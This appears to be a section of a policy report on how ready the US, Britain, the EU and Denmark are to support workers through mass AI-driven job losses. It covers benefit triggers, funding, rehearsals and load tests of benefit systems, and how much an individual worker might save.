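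## Checking whether existing plans are ready to use

Foreign shares, capital accounts and better unemployment benefits help only if a government has them in place before the losses come. Much of what governments and think tanks have published about AI and jobs hasn't reached that stage. Officials could carry out a plan tomorrow, but they can't carry out a proposal. Seven questions are enough to tell the two apart:

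- Which law allows the government to pay?
- Which published figure starts the extra help, and at what level?
- Where does the money come from?
- Has the payment system handled a surge of claims before?
- Which of the people likely to lose work would qualify?
- When does the extra help end?
- Which office is responsible?

An auditor should be able to look up each answer, for example in a law or a budget. A minister's speech doesn't count.

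One missing part can stop all the others from working. If each of the seven parts has a 90 percent chance of working and the failures are unrelated, there is only a 48 percent chance that all seven work. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar dependence when they rated 13 capabilities governments could use to respond to losing control of an AI system. In some scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute. A partial failure does less harm in a response to job losses, since a benefit that misses half the people who need it still helps the other half.

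*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a serious proposal written for the Washington think tank Third Way, leaves most of the questions open. It calls for a national minimum unemployment benefit, automatic extensions and wage insurance for older workers, but doesn't set the size of the benefit, the trigger level for extensions or the minimum age for wage insurance. Congress would have to settle all three before anyone could claim. The plan is most specific about funding. Taxing investment income more like wages would raise about $40 billion a year, and taxing gains that now escape tax at death would raise more than $200 billion over a decade, for a total of about $60 billion a year. At 8.5 percent unemployment, the more generous benefits costed earlier would add about $190 billion a year to spending, so the taxes would take just over three years to cover one year of those benefits.

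### Four systems compared

The table covers help in a large wave of job losses, as the rules stood in late 2026.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Exists | Exists for ordinary benefits, missing for extra help | Exists for retraining grants, missing for benefits | Exists for ordinary benefits, missing for extra help |
| Trigger for extra help | Exists but is hard to reach; a better one is proposed | Missing | Exists: usually 200 job losses | Missing |
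| Money | Exists, but some state funds are in debt | Exists for ordinary benefits | Exists but is tiny; a larger budget is proposed | Exists for ordinary benefits |
| Payment system tried in a surge | Exists, but failed many people in 2020 | Exists; it coped in 2020, with more fraud | Missing, because member states pay workers | Exists; tried only in a smaller surge |
| Coverage | Partial; help for graduates and the self-employed is proposed | Broad, but mostly limited to people with little money | Partial; people never hired are left out | Broad, including many graduates |
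| Rule for ending extra help | Exists, but can end it too early | Missing | Exists: about two years | Missing |
| Responsible body | Exists, but divided between states and Washington | Exists for benefits; ministers have named none for a job-loss plan | Exists for the grants | Exists |

### The United States

The United States has an answer to every question on paper, but the answers are weak. Extended Benefits has a trigger, for example, but claims in 2026 were far below it. States that run out of money can borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits, but in 2025 California still owed roughly $20 billion from the pandemic. When a state takes years to repay, its employers pay higher federal taxes, which makes hiring more expensive after the recession that caused the debt.

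Senator Wyden's bill would fix the trigger and much of the coverage, but it is only a draft. Many other recent bills in Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News.

The Trump administration has mainly chosen research and retraining. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, directed the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work that would plan for several scenarios. It also suggested using existing discretionary money to retrain people who lose jobs to AI, but it created no new benefit.

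Officials have justified this caution largely by arguing that the danger is small or brief. In November 2025 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said companies were deciding they didn't need to hire new graduates, but he expected any downturn to be temporary (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Productivity Gains May Lead to Temporary Employment Downturn*). In May 2026 he said the data did not yet show anyone losing their job to AI (Lee 2026, *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs*). A government task force was studying possible future effects. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, has also dismissed as a fantasy of the left the idea of people living on government benefits instead of working.

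Hassett's two statements fit the payroll evidence fairly well, since firms have hired fewer young people without dismissing more of them. They are good reasons not to spend much now, but a faulty trigger is still worth fixing because the repair costs almost nothing while unemployment stays low. If Hassett is right that any downturn will be temporary, temporary benefits are the right response. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to a permanent income for everyone than to a few more months of support for someone looking for work.

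### Britain

On 8 July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked Kate Dearden, Britain's minister for employment rights, what the government had done in case retraining fell short and people lost jobs. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Dearden called the evidence that AI reduces employment "quite inconclusive" and spoke about giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said there was no sign of net job losses in Britain. As a reason for concern, he said the AI industry now needed less than two days to add $1 billion of revenue, compared with about 180 days in 2023.

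An MP then asked what the government's AI and Future of Work Unit had produced, how many people it employed and which minister was accountable for it. Narayan replied that the unit had become the AI Economics Institute, led by the MIT economist Simon Johnson, and was still recruiting. Narayan offered to send staff numbers later. None of the ministers named a benefit, a trigger or a contingency plan.

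The written answers since then are similar. In August the MP Afzal Khan asked what the Department for Work and Pensions was doing to reduce the risk of displacement. Its minister Andrew Western replied in September, listing the institute's research, free AI courses for adults and training for more than 400,000 young people, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). In a second answer with the same title, UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), Western told another MP, Catherine Fookes, on 16 November that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", and also mentioned £23 million for the institute. Two weeks later he told Fookes that the government was monitoring both job creation and displacement, according to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026).

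Research and courses may well be useful, but they don't provide an income to people who lose their jobs. The AI Economics Institute (2026), a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the science department, gathers evidence and builds models and scenarios. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and how Britain needs to prepare. The same package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats. The UK Government says a separate AI Taskforce will work to transform public services and increase growth. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's evidence of 30 November, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), set out four principles for AI, covering human control, transparency, independent checks and the use of AI for good.

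The way Britain ranks emergencies may help explain the gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that its national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and treats AI as a long-running pressure instead of a possible sudden crisis. Officials could have an unpublished plan for mass job losses, but workers can't take it into account when deciding how much to save.

Britain has ordinary benefits that could handle a large number of new claims. Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes, received about 950,000 claims in the second half of March 2020 and paid most of them on time. Officials relaxed their checks to do this, and overpayments rose to 14.5 percent of spending on the benefit in 2020–21. The tax authority also receives pay records from employers every payday, which helped the government improvise wage subsidies within weeks.

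The money is modest, however. New Style Jobseeker's Allowance, which requires past contributions, pays about £95 a week for up to six months, or about £2,500 in total. In 2025 the government consulted on a higher, time-limited payment. Universal Credit can last much longer, but people with more than £16,000 in savings can't get it.

### The European Union and Denmark

The European Union doesn't pay unemployment benefits, but it has a fund for large redundancies, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers. Its trigger is unusually clear: a member state can normally apply when a company and its suppliers shed at least 200 workers within four months. Since 2021 the cause hasn't mattered, so layoffs due to AI count. The fund pays for training and job-search help for up to two years, once the European Parliament and the national governments have approved the money.

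That trigger suits a factory closure better than a slow decline in office work. In *How Europe Can Survive the AI Labor Transition*, Coakley (2026) expects AI to take over a job's tasks gradually, before the job itself disappears. An insurer that leaves 50 posts unfilled every four months would never reach the threshold.

The fund is also small, with a ceiling since 2024 of €30 million a year in 2018 prices. Coakley cites a German projection that AI could reshape or eliminate 1.6 million jobs in Germany over 15 years, or about 107,000 a year. If the fund spent its whole budget on those workers, each would get about €280 and the other 26 EU countries would get nothing. Coakley proposes reserving money for job losses from AI in the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

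The EU has shown it can borrow quickly. In 2020 it created a scheme called SURE, which lent €98 billion to 19 countries, mainly to subsidise the wages of people on reduced hours. The scheme ended in 2022, so reviving it would require a new law.

Denmark is better prepared because its ordinary benefits are generous enough to meet much of the need. Unemployment funds pay members 90 percent of their former wage, capped at a little over 20,000 kroner a month, for up to two years. Members contribute to the funds, and taxes cover much of the cost. Roughly three in four workers belong to a fund, and many new graduates can claim for a shorter period without having had a job. Other people with little money can apply for a separate benefit.

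Denmark has no automatic trigger for longer benefits. During the pandemic, its parliament had to pass laws to pause the count toward the two-year limit. The funds also haven't faced a surge like the American one. Danish unemployment rose from under 4 percent to over 5 percent in the spring of 2020, while wage subsidies kept many people in their jobs. The system looks ready for faster turnover and for a recession of ordinary length, but two years of benefits would not be enough if demand for labor fell permanently.

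### Rehearsing a wave of job losses

Governments can find many of these gaps before a crisis through tabletop exercises, in which the officials who would run the response work together through an invented emergency that unfolds in stages. In the first stage, three insurers might replace 20,000 claims handlers in a week. A month later, benefit claims might have tripled in two cities while national unemployment has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. In the third stage, extra payments might be about to end when hiring hasn't recovered.

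Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking at each stage who would notice the problem, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. The organiser of the exercise records how long each decision takes and asks to see the law that permits it. The exercise has exposed a failure if two agencies claim the same decision, if no agency claims it, or if participants answer that parliament would pass a new law.

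Britain already does something like this for other emergencies. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a "red team" look for weaknesses. But rehearsals help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus found that the country was not ready for a severe influenza pandemic. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

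A tabletop exercise can't show whether the computers will cope. That takes a load test, in which engineers send artificial claims through a copy of the benefit system at increasing rates until something fails. The test has to include every step between the application form and the bank, because the slowest one limits the rest:

claims per week = the smallest of (online forms, identity checks, staff reviews ÷ share of claims needing review)

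An office might be able to receive 100,000 claim forms and check 60,000 identities a week. If it has 200 reviewers who each work 30 productive hours a week, and a review takes 45 minutes, they can complete 8,000 reviews a week. If a tenth of claims need a review, that is enough for 80,000 claims, so identity checks limit the office to 60,000. If a quarter need one, because many claimants are freelancers or have had several employers, the office can process only 32,000. Testing it with only simple claims would give a capacity of 60,000, almost twice the actual figure.

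Planners also need to test whether an unemployment office could cope with years of rising claims, because a system that passes a test of a six-week surge could still fail over a longer period. In May 2025 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, warned that unemployment could reach 20 percent within one to five years, TechRadar reports. If American unemployment rose from 4 to 20 percent over two years, about 27 million more people would be out of work, or 260,000 more each week. Even if all of them applied for benefits, the additional applications would be far below the six million in the worst week of 2020. But the office would have to pay a growing number of people for years, while its staff grew tired and more claimants reached the end of their benefits.

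Officials should decide what counts as failure before the test, so that nobody can explain away a bad result. In this table, the 87 percent figure is a US federal standard, and the other limits are suggestions.

| Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Time from the trigger to a lawful order to pay | More than two weeks |
| First payments made within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state | Fewer than 87 percent |
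| Time to clear the backlog after a surge | More than four weeks |
| Honest test claims that the checks hold up for over a week | More than 2 percent |
| Fraudulent test claims that the system pays | More than 5 percent |
| Extra payments that stop on the wrong date | Any |

A small real payment would reveal problems that artificial claims miss. The government could send one dollar to 10,000 randomly chosen workers. If 600 payments failed because of old bank details, the same failure rate in a programme for ten million people would leave about 600,000 unpaid.

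### How much a worker should save now

People who say that nobody can count on public help are right about new programmes and mostly wrong about old ones. None of the four systems has a tested plan for large, lasting job losses from AI. But American states have paid regular unemployment benefits in every recession since the Second World War, and a Danish fund member can look up today what they would receive. A worker can therefore subtract benefits that are already law from the savings they need, and should count proposals as zero:

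savings needed = monthly living costs × months without work − benefits already in law

Because a first payment may be late, the result should be at least about two months' living costs. The next table uses the earlier example of someone who earns $60,000 and spends nine months without work. It assumes they save a tenth of their pay and can live on $3,000 a month.

| Rules | Benefits over nine months | Savings needed | Time to save it |
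|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $3,300 | $23,700 | 4 years |
| A state that pays half of former pay for 26 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | 2 years |
| Denmark | More than $25,000 | $6,000 | 1 year |
| The 2025 Senate bill, if it became law and unemployment reached 5.5 percent | $33,750 | $6,000 | 1 year |

The bill would reduce what the Florida worker needs by $17,700, which is three years of saving. Until Congress passes it, the worker still needs $23,700. States can also cut existing benefits, as Florida did in 2012 when it reduced its 26-week maximum, so someone who could easily save a few thousand dollars more has good reason to.

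British workers also need substantial savings, because their contributory benefit is worth about as much as Florida's. But savings above £16,000 stop them from getting Universal Credit until they have spent the excess. Saving is still sensible, because the money is available at once, while Universal Credit normally takes five weeks to arrive.

These targets cover only the job search, not the $60,000 the worker loses over the next five years if the new job pays less, or the far larger loss if there is no new job. An American graduate who doesn't qualify for unemployment benefits would need the full $27,000 to cover nine months without work, and few people have saved that much before their first job.
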